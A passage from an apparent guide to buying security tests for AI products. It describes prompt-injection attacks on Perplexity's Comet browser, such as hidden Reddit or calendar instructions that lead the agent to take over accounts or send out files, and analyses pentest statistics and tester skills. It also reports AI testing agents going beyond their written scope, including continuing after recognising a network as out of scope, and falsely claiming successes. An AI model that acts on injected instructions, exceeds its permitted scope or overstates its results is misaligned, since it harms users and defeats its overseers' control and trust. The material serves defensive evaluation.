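The possible damage should be stated just as precisely, because a model may resist attacks with one goal better than attacks with another. The rewritten attacks of Chen and colleagues succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 40.57% of tasks when the attacker wanted only to change the answer, but on 7.90% when the attacker wanted to change something in an application.

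A finding about the shop's assistant might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | The attached receipt, with hidden text posing as a manager's approval |
| Starting state | New chat, test customer A, one order worth £80, guardrails on |
| Version | Model release, system prompt version and date of the test |
| Goal, set in advance | The refund service pays £80 |
| Tries | 55 while drafting, then 40 with the finished receipt |
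| Successes | 6 of the final 40 |
| Control that failed | The refund service does not enforce the £50 limit, which exists only in the system prompt |
| Possible damage | A customer can get a refund above the limit without approval |

From this, the developers know to put the limit in the refund service instead of rewording the system prompt. They can also rerun the same forty tries after the fix, although forty failures would not prove that the attack's success rate had fallen to zero.

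### What outsiders found after the launch

On 25 July 2025, sixteen days after Perplexity launched Comet, the browser maker Brave reported a serious flaw in it to the company. Brave competes with Perplexity and was developing its own browsing agent, but it published enough detail for others to judge the claim. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an attack that starts with instructions hidden in a Reddit comment. When a user asks Comet to summarise the page, the assistant finds the user's email address, requests a login code for their Perplexity account, reads the code in Gmail and posts both in a reply to the comment, which lets the attacker take over the account.

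Perplexity first tried to fix the flaw on 27 July, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed on 13 August, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave later added a note saying that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully fixed this kind of attack. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* reports that Perplexity's head of communications told the press the flaw was fixed. That may have been true of the attack Brave had demonstrated but not of similar attacks.

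Other reports followed quickly. iTnews' *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say* describes how the security company Guardio tested Comet that August with fake shops, phishing and an injection inside a fake CAPTCHA. On 1 October, Brave reported that nearly invisible text in a screenshot could also carry instructions to the assistant. It published the finding on 21 October in Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, whose timeline lists no fix. ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025), dated 6 October, showed that hidden prompts could make Comet display phishing links, and Perplexity later raised its classification of the problem. Also on 6 October, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Warn of “CometJacking” Vulnerability in Perplexity’s AI Browser* (2025) described an attack that puts the instructions inside a link.

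Zenity's calendar attack is the best documented. When a user asks Comet to accept a meeting, instructions in the invitation lead the assistant to open files on the user's computer and send their contents to an attacker. Zenity reported this on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Four days later, Zenity found that the fix blocked the original attack but could be bypassed with a different form of file address. A second patch came on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed the fix on 13 February, 114 days after the first report.

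The first patch would have passed a retest that only replayed the original attack. Retesters should also try variations, especially when the repair blocks a particular wording or address. The final patch uses the browser's code to block the assistant from local files, so access no longer depends on the model's decision. When Zenity (2026) announced the flaw on 3 March, it also disclosed a second attack, which used the assistant to steal credentials through a password manager.

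In research published on 19 November 2025 and still disputed, the security firm SquareX warned of a hidden interface in Perplexity's Comet browser that could run commands on the user's computer, according to Hackread's *Hidden 'AI Key' in Perplexity's Comet Browser Allows Full Device Control*. SecurityWeek reports that SquareX conceded an attacker would first have to hijack a browser extension or get into Perplexity's own systems. Perplexity called the claims "entirely false" and said the interface needs developer mode and the user's consent. SquareX replied that Perplexity had silently updated Comet after seeing the demonstration, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*.

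The reports have continued in 2026, though most now concern several browsers at once. In June, *BioShocking AI* (Underhill, 2026) covered a technique for getting AI browsers to drop their safeguards. Researchers from LayerX had tried it on Comet and five other products, using a puzzle game that rewards wrong answers. On 7 August, *Claude, Gemini, Comet* (Zahn, 2026) reported that a single email had hijacked five AI browsers, including Comet. On 22 September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described how malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Comet and several rivals.

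### Did the hired testers miss these flaws?

The public record doesn't show that they did. A flaw that turns up after a test may have been known but not fully fixed, introduced later, outside the test's scope, or missed by the testers.

The evidence suggests that Brave's first report described a weakness Perplexity already knew about and had only partly fixed. In April, Trail of Bits had shown Perplexity that a page could make the assistant hand over the contents of Gmail when asked for a summary. Brave's attack in July also began with a summary and took data from Gmail. Polley's statement that Perplexity closed the gaps could still be true if the repairs stopped the five demonstrated attacks but not other versions of them. Perplexity's first fix for Brave's attack was incomplete in much the same way. That the earlier repairs were incomplete is an inference, because the changes Perplexity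 made between April and July are not public.

Some flaws may not have existed when Trail of Bits tested Comet, which was still unfinished. The screenshot feature, for example, may have been added later. Browsers have long been able to open local files, so the access that Zenity exploited is less likely to have been new, but the assistant may not yet have been allowed to use it.

The test's scope could explain others. SquareX's interface and the malicious extensions involve parts of the browser that a test of AI features might well leave out. The local files may or may not have been in scope.

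The testers may also have looked for some of these flaws and failed to find them. The published account covers attacks with a single goal and isn't presented as a complete list of findings, so Perplexity may have received unpublished warnings about local files or screenshots. The test itself was easy to miss. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, found no third-party testing of Comet, although its entry is recent enough to mention the hidden interface.

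A company that commissions a test could answer most of these questions from the scope, the full list of findings, the retest results and a record of changes to the product. It should keep all four together, because it will need them if someone outside the company reports a flaw soon after launch.

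## What do these tests find, and is it repaired?

The Comet test covered a single product, and most clients keep their results private. The largest set of published totals comes from the testing firm Cobalt, which gives its records, with clients' names removed, to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. The institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt's testers rated 32% of their findings in AI products as high risk, compared with 12% across all tests. Clients had repaired 38% of the high-risk AI findings, up from 21% in the previous edition, but this was the lowest share for any type of test.

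### How far to trust the 32%

Only some of the 16,500 tests concerned AI products. The published summary does not include the number, but it can be estimated from the percentages. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), prompt injection makes up 37.6% of AI findings, unsafe handling of the model's output 10.2%, disclosure of sensitive information 6.2% and excessive agency 4%. The smallest total that fits these percentages and the published share of each type that was severe is 402 findings. CyberCX (2026), a testing firm in Australia and New Zealand, reports about nine findings per engagement, and at that rate 402 findings would come from about 43 tests. This is a rough guess, and the true total could be several times larger, but the AI figures are probably based on a very small part of the 16,500 tests.

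Cobalt's severity figures for the rarer types may be based on very few findings. It calls plugin flaws and model theft "catastrophic when they land" and rates half of them severe, but they make up 0.5% of the 402 findings, or two.

The share of findings that are high risk is also different from the number of high-risk findings per product. If testers report 50 findings in a web shop and 19 in a chatbot, and six in each are high risk, the share is 12% for the shop and 32% for the chatbot. The share for AI products may be higher only because testers write up fewer small faults in them.

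CyberCX avoids this problem by counting tests instead of findings. Half of its penetration tests of AI applications in 2025 produced at least one severe finding. The rate for web applications was 26%, according to Shadow AI Watch, a website that summarised the firm's full report.

Neither firm's clients are a random sample. Shadow AI Watch suggests that companies that never buy a test are probably in a worse state, but buyers may also send in the products that worry them most. The testers decide what counts as severe, and alarming figures help both firms sell tests. But the two firms used different measures and both found that AI products did worse than the other systems they tested. That makes it believable that AI products are worse, but it doesn't establish the exact multiple of 2.7 that Cobalt advertises.

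Cobalt adds that the multiple has held steady for two years and concludes that the products' novelty can't explain it. But the 32% in Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* came from AI tests between 2022 and 2025, and the new edition covers five years, so many of the same findings probably appear in both.

### Old flaws and simple attacks

SQL injection was the most common finding in Cobalt's 2024 AI tests, at 19.4% of the total. Unsafe handling of the model's output was second at 14.5%, and prompt injection made up 11.5%. Prompt injection rose to 37.6% in the 2026 figures, perhaps because the products changed or testers began looking harder for it, though chance may also have played a part. The 2024 percentages are consistent with a total of only 165 findings, 32 of them SQL injection, so a few badly built products could have put SQL injection at the top.

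Microsoft's internal red team found a similar mixture. Bullwinkel and colleagues report in a January 2025 paper that the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. Some of the products were standalone models, and the rest were copilots, plugins and other applications built around a model. The paper describes cases but gives no rates, so it can't be used to check Cobalt's percentages.

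In one of Microsoft's cases, a video-processing product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free program for handling video. The old version allowed server-side request forgery through a crafted video file, an attack that did not involve the model. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access.

Another case did involve a model, which accepted both text and images. It usually refused when testers typed a request for help with something illegal, but often complied when they laid the instructions over an image, which anyone with basic photo-editing software could do.

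### Three cases from testers' clients

Microsoft's team did this work before agents were common, but accounts from hired testers in 2025 and 2026 describe much the same mixture. Testing firms presumably choose striking cases to publish, so their accounts are better evidence of how products fail than of how often they do.

Quarkslab, a security firm, took over an administrator's account on a customer's live product, then rebuilt the flaws in a mock medical assistant so it could publish them. The product's web page treated the model's output as safe, so if a user asked the model to include code in its reply, the user's browser ran it. On its own, this flaw let attackers do little more than attack themselves. But the site kept each user's login token in a cookie that such code could read, and every conversation had a predictable address that any logged-in user could open. An attacker could plant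 the code in a conversation and send its address to an administrator. When the administrator opened it, the code sent the administrator's login token to the attacker.

Quarkslab's main recommendation was to treat the model's replies as untrusted text and make them harmless before displaying them. It also told the customer to check who was allowed to open a conversation. Web developers have long used both measures, and neither requires changing the model.

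*Assessing the Security of AI Chatbots* (Roitburd and Kimmes, 2026) describes a platform on which users could create their own chatbots. The testers logged in as ordinary users and requested a list of the chatbots they could use. The server returned two, numbered 130 and 132. The testers guessed that chatbot 134 might exist and sent a request to add themselves to its list of permitted users. The server accepted the request without checking whether they owned the chatbot. They could have done the same to any other chatbot on the platform, including those that held their owners' documents.

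The testers didn't need to send a message to any model. CyberCX's testers found a related mistake, according to Shadow AI Watch. Some products let the model decide what a user could access, and testers could write messages that made it misidentify the user.

In the third case, the chatbot gave customer records to a tester who simply asked for them. Black Lantern Security's *Artificial Foolishness* (2026) describes a development version of a client's chatbot, which the firm found during a routine scan of the client's internet-facing systems. The site immediately logged the tester in as an administrator. The tester tried prompt injection for an hour without success, but the chatbot explained that it turned requests into database queries and listed the tables it could reach. When the tester asked for everything in a table of customer data, the chatbot replied that the table was too large and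 offered the first hundred rows. The tester accepted, and the client took the chatbot offline the same day.

In this case, the defences against injection worked. The chatbot disclosed the records because its developers had connected it to real customer data and built it to answer questions about that data. It would have had a perfect score on a test that measured only how often injections succeeded.

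### Is a leaked system prompt a vulnerability?

A hundred customer records are plainly a serious loss. Testers and their critics disagree about findings where the model misbehaves but nobody loses anything.

Willing (2025) reports on a dispute of this kind in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in the chatbot on train operator Eurostar's website. Eurostar hadn't hired the firm. Donald was using the site and tested the chatbot under Eurostar's disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws.

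With each new message, the customer's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server, but the server checked only that the newest message had passed the guardrail. By putting a harmless message last and rewriting an earlier one, Donald got the model to reveal its name and its system prompt. The chat window also displayed any web code the model wrote, though only in Donald's own browser. The server also accepted made-up conversation numbers. Donald thought an attacker might be able to use this to plant code in another customer's chat, but did not test it.

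Eurostar responded, in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot had never been connected to customer accounts and that no data was at risk. Critics of the report argued that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities. In their view, a vulnerability requires an attacker to cross a security boundary and cause harm that the tester can demonstrate, whereas getting past a public help chatbot's guardrail only lets users steer the model, which they can already do to some extent. Some AI companies, including Anthropic, publish their own chatbots' system prompts. The critics accepted that the chat window should not display raw web code, but considered this a minor bug as long as it affected only the person who typed it.

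The critics are right about the damage that Donald demonstrated, and Donald also thought the bigger risk would come once the chatbot could reach personal data. But a bug that affects only the attacker may look minor because the tester cannot see the rest of the system. Nastaj (2025), in *From the AI Red Teaming Diary*, describes a logistics company's support chat where code in a message also seemed to run only in the tester's own window. Nastaj had access to the administrators' application as well. When an administrator opened the conversation there, the same code ran in the administrator's browser and could steal the login. An outsider with only the chat window could only have guessed this.

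The severity of one weakness can also depend on another. A website can tell browsers which other sites they may load images from, and testers usually treat a loose setting as a minor fault. cirosec's *Penetration Testing LLM-Based Web Applications* (2026) describes a product with such a setting and a model vulnerable to prompt injection. An attacker could make the model write an image address that contained customers' email addresses. The browser then sent those email addresses to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

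How much a leaked system prompt matters depends on what it contains and what relies on it. If the shop's assistant recites its instructions, customers learn that refunds are capped at £50, which matters little. If the prompt contains a password, the leak is serious. If the £50 limit is set only in the prompt, the shop has a serious problem whether or not the prompt leaks.

A report should rate the damage testers demonstrated and separately describe the damage they fear. Otherwise, two firms could test the same chatbot and give it very different ratings. Readers should also be cautious about the 32%, because testers who rate by what might happen will report a larger share of high-risk findings.

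### Repair rates and repair times

Repair can go wrong before anyone looks at the code. Donald first reported the Eurostar flaws in June and heard nothing for weeks. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced its disclosure programme and later said it had no record of the report. At one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed the fixes before publishing, but Donald still did not know whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

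Cobalt's clients repaired only 38.4% of their high-risk AI findings, compared with 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Cobalt says two AI findings were left open for every one repaired, but a 38.4% repair rate means about 1.6 were left open for every one repaired.

In the same research, the Cyentia Institute found that the median organisation repairs 86% of its high-risk findings across all its tests. This figure is not directly comparable with the 38%. The 38% pools the AI findings of every client, so a few clients with many open findings could pull it down.

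The median time to repair a high-risk AI finding rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt regards this as progress and may well be right, because the median includes only repaired findings and can rise when a company starts repairing the hard ones. Suppose a company has 24 high-risk findings. In the first year it repairs five of them, after 5, 12, 19, 24 and 36 days, so it has repaired 21% and the median is 19 days. In the second year it also repairs four of the difficult ones, which have been open for 90, 150, 200 and 300 days. It has now repaired 38%, and the median of the nine times is 36 days, even though nobody has become slower.

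The median would also rise if developers had become slower, and the published figures can't rule this out. The two numbers may not be comparable, because Cobalt's 2025 report calls the 19 days a mean. Still, 36 days is not unusual, since Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) gives 39 days as the median organisation's time for high-risk findings of all kinds.

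Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026) recommends a different measure, the half-life: the time until half of all findings are repaired, counting those still open. The company in the example has no half-life yet, because it has repaired only nine of its 24 findings. A buyer comparing its record with other companies' should use the half-life or the share repaired, and be wary of the median repair time.

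### Why prompt injection findings stay open

Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, largely blames the low repair rate on flaws inside the models, which clients often can't fix themselves (*One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*). That can't be the whole explanation, because SQL injection and missing access checks are in the client's own code, and the client can repair them as it would in any other product. Cobalt's 2025 report also mentions a lack of expertise and pressure to launch quickly, with security teams often brought in late.

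Ollmann's explanation fits prompt injection better, since a client can't patch that flaw in a rented model. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair instead, to make an attack cost more than it would earn.

Roitburd and Kimmes suggest a guardrail model as a partial remedy, but they emphasize permissions more. They say the model must never have more access than the person using it. A user who misleads the model can then reach only what they could already access. This rule doesn't stop an attacker from hiding an instruction in an email to misuse the access of the person who reads it, as happened with Comet.

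Even this rule can take a lot of work to apply to a finished product. According to cirosec, passing each user's own credentials through to the tools is relatively complicated, which is one reason assistants so often run on service accounts with too much access. Replacing such an account may mean changing every tool the assistant uses, so a finding like this can easily stay open for months, even if everyone agrees on the fix.

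It can also be hard to say when an injection finding is closed. In the sample finding about the shop, a receipt with hidden text produced an £80 refund in 6 of 40 tries. The developers might reword the system prompt and reduce the successes to 1 in 40, but a patient customer could keep sending receipts until one worked. If they enforced the £50 limit in the refund service, an £80 refund would be impossible, although the receipt could still mislead the model into sending £50. The shop's repair rate would then depend partly on whether the testers had titled the finding "refunds above the limit", which would be closed, or "receipts can give the assistant instructions", which would still be open.

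The shop can accept the remaining risk or remove it. To remove it, the shop could have an employee approve every refund, or take the refund tool away from the assistant and lose much of the reason for having the assistant. According to Cobalt's 2025 report, many organisations leave such weaknesses unrepaired, sometimes without consciously deciding to. A deliberate decision is better, provided that someone with the authority to make it signs it and records the facts behind it. For a chatbot like Eurostar's, the main fact would be that it has no access to customer accounts. Anyone who later connects it to the booking system will then know which findings to reopen.

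## What skills does the work need, and how much depends on who does it?

Finding the flaws in AI products takes different skills. Guessing that a platform hosts a chatbot numbered 134 is ordinary web testing. Noticing that a fake warning works only if its spelling mistakes are left in, as happened in the Comet test, takes patience with a model's odd behaviour. A buyer needs to know which skills the product requires and how to recognise people who have them.

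### The skills and what each one finds

| Skill | What it could reveal about the shop's assistant |
|---|---|
| Web and cloud security | Anyone on the internet can open the folder where the shop stores uploaded receipts |
| Identity and permissions | The assistant's service account can change delivery addresses, which the assistant never needs to do |
| Model behaviour over long conversations | The assistant refuses an undeserved refund at first but agrees after thirty messages |
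| Retrieval engineering | A customer's product review outranks the returns policy when someone asks about deadlines |
| Experiment design | Receipts with hidden instructions get refunds no more often than the same receipts without them |
| Scripting of attacks | One wording in two hundred gets past the guardrail |
| Clear reporting | The developers learn which part to repair and how to repeat the attack |

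The first two skills matter for any online product. OWASP advises combining attacks on the model with conventional application security testing, so a team with only the other five skills would leave part of the testing undone.

Testing long conversations takes someone who keeps track of what the model has already accepted and builds on it. OWASP also wants testers to provoke failures that no single message would cause. They can fill the context window, the limited text a model can take in at once, to see whether the assistant still follows its earliest instructions, or make a tool fail halfway through a task. If a refund goes through but the confirmation never arrives, the assistant may issue it again.

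Retrieval engineering is knowing how the search chooses and ranks passages. A tester without it might plant a malicious review, see no effect and conclude that the assistant is safe, when the search never retrieved the review.

Experiment design is the skill conventional testers are most likely to lack. Suppose a tester submits forty receipts with hidden instructions to an AI assistant, and it grants six refunds it should have refused. To check whether the hidden text caused this, the tester needs to submit the same receipts without the instructions. If the assistant still grants five refunds, the hidden text may have had no effect, and the more useful finding is that the assistant grants improper refunds even without an attack.

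Scripting makes such comparisons practical. If an attack works on average once in fifty independent tries, a tester needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work. At a minute each, that is about two and a half hours of typing. A script can run the tries unattended, but it has to reset the test account each time and check the refund service's records, because an assistant may report a refund it never sent.

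### Can a good web tester learn the rest?

Past tests strongly support hiring a web tester, since many of the flaws they found were old ones and the attacks on models were often basic. A good web tester could probably learn those attacks in a few weeks, while someone who knows only models would need far longer to learn web security.

The main reason to hire a specialist is that testers bring habits from their earlier work. A tester used to web flaws, which can usually be exploited on every attempt, may try an injection twice, see two refusals and move on, even though a later attempt might succeed. CSET's *AI red teaming design threat models and tools* makes a similar point about testers in general, that their assumptions limit which weaknesses they can identify. A tester who has never seen an agent carry false information from one session into the next is unlikely to check for it.

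usd's *OWASP “Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026) argues for testing the whole product, including its web pages, mobile apps, data flows and permissions. usd is a German firm that sells such tests, but other firms' published cases support its view. Nobody seems to have run the obvious experiment, which would set web testers and AI specialists to work on the same product.

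The shop's assistant handles money and reads files from strangers, so testing it requires knowledge of both web security and AI models. If the shop can afford only one person, a web tester who has already attacked several products built on models is a safer choice than a model specialist who has never attacked a payment service. The case for the specialist is stronger if the assistant remembers customers for months or works with other agents.

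### OWASP's criteria for choosing a firm

A buyer comparing firms can start with OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, published in February 2026. According to Help Net Security, the signs of a strong firm include reproducible multi-turn tests, custom attacks that lead to new findings, and experience with systems that keep information between sessions. Such a firm also has people check every high-severity finding and explains what each technical failure would mean for the business.

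Warning signs include passing off a stock library of jailbreaks as the firm's own work and making vague promises of "one-click" testing or complete coverage. A firm that checks only the model's written output, and not the tools it calls, is a poor choice for testing an agent.

OWASP expects different things of a firm depending on the product:

| | Chatbots and retrieval systems | Agents |
|---|---|---|
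| Attacks | Long hostile conversations, invented personas, planted documents that displace genuine ones | Altered tool calls, poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, a user's agent calling an administrator's tool |
| Repetition | Repeated attempts, because models behave differently across sessions | Tests that follow stored information from one session to the next |
| Measures | Rates of successful jailbreaks and guardrail bypasses, frequency of invented facts, severity of leaks | Rates of mistaken and unsafe tool calls, spread of bad data between agents |

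usd objects that this division is too broad, since even a "simple" chatbot may process sensitive data or trigger actions. The shop's assistant shows the danger. It looks like a chatbot, and a buyer in a hurry might file it under the first column, but it sends refunds and belongs in the second. Buyers should choose the column by what the product can do.

usd also thinks OWASP gives automated tools too much prominence. As a firm that sells its experts' time, it has an interest in saying so, and stronger AI systems have since weakened the argument.

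Some of the criteria concern how the firm works. OWASP wants logs that let developers replay a multi-step attack. Such a log should include the model's replies and tool calls as well as the tester's messages. OWASP also warns against severity scores if the firm doesn't explain how it calculated them.

Buyers should also ask how long the firm keeps their data, who can read it and whether it goes to another company's model. The last question is easy to forget, but a tester who pastes leaked customer records into an AI assistant to help write up the leak may expose them again.

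### Work samples, disclosures, competitions and certificates

Criteria for choosing a firm don't cover which of its staff will do the test. A firm may send its best-known researcher to the sales meeting and someone else to the test, so the buyer should ask for the names of the people who will do the work and judge them individually.

A work sample is usually the best evidence of skill. The buyer can read an old report, with the client's details removed, and check whether the testers recorded exact inputs, counted their attempts and named the control that failed. But the report can't show what the testers missed, and the firm will have picked a good one. A short paid trial avoids both problems. The shop could plant five flaws in a copy of its assistant, such as a missing permission check and a search index that ignores permissions, and give each candidate a day to test it. Five flaws are too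 few to rank two good candidates, but a candidate who finds only a jailbreak has a clear gap in skills.

Public disclosures show that a tester has found a flaw in a real product, rather than one planted for an exercise, and how they explain it to a company that may not want to hear about it. But outside researchers choose their own targets and can take months, while a hired tester has to work on the client's product, perhaps for only eight days. Many good testers have few disclosures because their clients' reports are confidential.

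A tester's competition record usually comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into prepared systems to retrieve a hidden string of text. A good record shows technical skill. According to *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the organisers of such contests define the goal and the flag proves success, whereas in a real test people have to choose which weaknesses to pursue, decide whether their evidence supports a finding, and stay within a scope that may cover only part of a connected network.

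A certificate shows that its holder met a standard on a certain date. OWASP's *AI Exchange* advertises the "first and only AI security certification". Buyers should check when the holder passed and whether the exam required breaking into a working system or only answering questions. OWASP's list of risks for agents dates from December 2025, so nobody who qualified before then was examined on it. An older web security certificate can still be good evidence of skill, because web flaws such as missing permission checks have changed much less.

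### An experiment with forty testers

It is hard to measure how much the choice of tester matters, because two testers rarely attack the same system under the same conditions. Yu and colleagues set up such a comparison in a November 2026 study. They matched forty people in twenty pairs, mainly by penetration-testing experience, and randomly chose one person in each pair who could use an AI assistant. The assistant was Claude Code, a program that lets a model write and run commands, running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

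The target was a simulated company network, not an AI product. It had an internet-facing zone and three internal zones behind a firewall, with web applications, databases, and Windows and Linux machines. Each tester was given a separate copy of the network, one starting address and a written scope, and had eight hours to test. Two experts rated the severity of each accepted finding from one point (information only) to eight (complete control of a machine), and a third helped settle disagreements.

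| Result | With the AI assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Median number of findings | 14 | 2 |
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| Testers with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Different findings across the group | 104 | 62 |

The assistant made a large difference. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester who had it reported more findings and scored higher. Some of the extra findings were serious, since assisted testers averaged 9.4 findings of high or critical severity, compared with 4.1 for the others.

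However, the comparison may exaggerate the benefit. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with penetration-testing experience, nearly all in mainland China, and 95% had used such tools for testing in the previous year. If the forty testers had similar habits, many in the unassisted group were working without tools they normally rely on.

The highest score, 158 points, came from someone working without the AI assistant. It was about twelve times the unassisted group's median and almost 30% of all the points that group earned. In the assisted group, the best score was only 2.4 times the median. At least in this experiment, the choice of person mattered much more without the assistant than with it. It is not known how the top scorer would have done with the assistant.

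The unassisted group found sixteen flaws that the other group missed, ten of high severity and one critical. Each group missed flaws the other found, so there were probably some that neither found. A test that finds nothing serious may therefore have missed a serious flaw.

The routes into the internal network also differed. Twelve of the thirteen assisted testers who got inside first broke into the same web application. Two unassisted testers got in through the network's gateway, which no assisted tester managed. One assisted tester told the AI to try the gateway, but the attempt failed and the AI moved on to another route. A company that hires two firms for independent opinions may therefore get much the same opinion twice if both rely on the same model. It could ask the second firm to use a different model or to have one person work without AI for part of the time.

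Human judgement still affected the results in the assisted group. When the AI reported that it had tried every possible attack, one tester asked it to search more widely, and it found another way in and reached the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped.

These results apply most directly to the conventional parts of an AI product, such as its web pages and servers. They may not hold for prompt injection or for a search index that ignores permissions. Unlike a hired team, each participant worked alone and received about $150 for completing the study, whatever they found.

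### Out-of-scope actions and false findings

The assisted testers attacked things they had no permission to attack far more often than the unassisted ones. Yu and colleagues counted 505 of these out-of-scope actions in the assisted group and 8 in the other. Four people were responsible for 87% of the 505, so the total is a poor guide to how a typical tester behaved. Still, fifteen of the twenty assisted testers went out of scope at least once, compared with two of the unassisted.

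In one case, the AI proposed several next steps, including an attack on a network outside the scope. The tester chose that option, perhaps without checking the address. The AI treated the choice as permission and continued even after identifying the network as outside the written scope. In another case, a tester asked the AI to check the connection to two permitted networks, and it found a third and tested that too.

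The assistant also created more work for the reviewers who checked the findings. They rejected 105 of the assisted group's 411 candidate findings, or 25.5%. The published averages imply about 27 rejections out of 139 for the unassisted group, or 19%. The assisted testers were only a little less accurate, but the reviewers had almost four times as many bad claims to reject. One report named the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords, which could have led a developer to repair a machine that had no fault.

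Yu and colleagues also let the same AI work alone for the same length of time. It produced 22 findings and 76 points, more than most of the unassisted testers, but none of its findings were on the internal network. It kept working on one web application long after a person might have moved on, and it went out of scope 73 times. A buyer who saw only the number of findings would have overrated it.

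### What stronger models can do

AI can do more than that result shows. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is a cheap model, and using it cost only about $7.50 per assisted tester. Within weeks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for two much stronger models from OpenAI.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate weakness for models to find. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

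The models received a goal and no further human help. They had to recover a scrambled copy of an administrator's password from the research part of the network, which would give them control of its Windows machines. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so at least half of its runs would have been unfinished after the eight hours the forty testers had.

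AISI listed several caveats. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, although automated protection was running. A faulty router setting also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most companies' networks, the network had no cloud services or real users.

Even so, a buyer can no longer assume that an AI agent will get stuck at the edge of a network. The strongest models can also find new flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Cheaper models also tend to catch up. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, performed about as well on a set of narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months earlier.

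Older studies are less encouraging. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, summarises a review of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. The reviewers found that agents coped with the separate stages of an attack but lost track of passwords, routes and permissions when moving between them. In one benchmark, only 31% of attempts succeeded from start to finish. But results depend heavily on the software around the model. A research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, compared with three for the next best system tested.

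Agents have also been poor judges of their own success. In *From Assistant to Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), three AI testing systems reported 132 successes over 360 runs, but the researchers accepted only 69. The systems used GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, which are well behind the models that AISI tested, so newer systems may make fewer false claims. It would still be unwise to let the same model carry out an attack and decide whether it worked, since an independent check is usually easy, such as looking at whether the money moved in the shop's case.

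Success on the range is also easier to define than success in a penetration test. The models had one goal and a clear sign that they had reached it, as in a capture-the-flag contest. A client also wants to know about other weaknesses, including those that wouldn't help an attacker get the administrator's password. The client also has to tell the agent what counts as harm. An undeserved refund harms the shop, for example, but the refund service records it the same way as a deserved one.

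Some evidence suggests that human guidance still helps. OWASP's *LLM Exploit Generation Guide 2.0* (2026) compares attacks that people guided with attacks that AI agents carried out alone, both against live targets. Both approaches reduced the expertise an attacker needed, but some was still required. The agents working alone were often noisy and repetitive, while guided attacks could be quieter. This difference matters to a client who wants to know whether its staff would notice a careful intruder.

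When AISI used AI to look for faulty settings in its own cloud systems, it similarly found that the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results that were easier to act on. AISI has not measured how much a person could improve on the models' performance in its hardest range, so the value of guidance for the latest models is uncertain.

### Containment in the contract

AI systems have entered real systems outside the test during security testing, so the contract has to cover containment. Using a better model does not remove the risk. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests of that model also found scope violations.

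The forty-tester study suggests that neither a written scope nor a person watching the screen is enough to keep an agent within scope. Yu and colleagues recommend technical limits, such as a gateway that blocks connections to any address outside the scope. For the shop, the gateway should let the agent reach only the test copy, plus the model provider if the agent's model runs there. The copy must not be able to send real emails or issue real refunds, because an agent that can't reach the internet might still get the shop's assistant to act for it.

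The review that Markovic describes also advises that when an agent finds a password, it should record where the password came from, who owns it and where it may be used before trying it anywhere. The review adds that the testing system should restore every file, permission and scheduled task that the agent changes, and that somebody should check that it has. In the shop's test, the clean-up would include removing false notes from the assistant's memory and planted documents from the search index, because any that reached the live product would create the kind of weakness the test was meant to find.

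The contract should also specify which models the testers may use, where the client's data may go, and who can stop every agent at once. That person must be available whenever the agents are running, which may well include overnight, since the median run on AISI's range lasted more than fifteen hours.

### What a buyer should still pay people for

Paying someone a day rate to type in known attacks or scan for familiar flaws makes little sense, because AI agents can do much of that work. Agents may also already be the better choice for some of the harder work of breaking into networks. A firm that refuses to use them should explain how its clients benefit.

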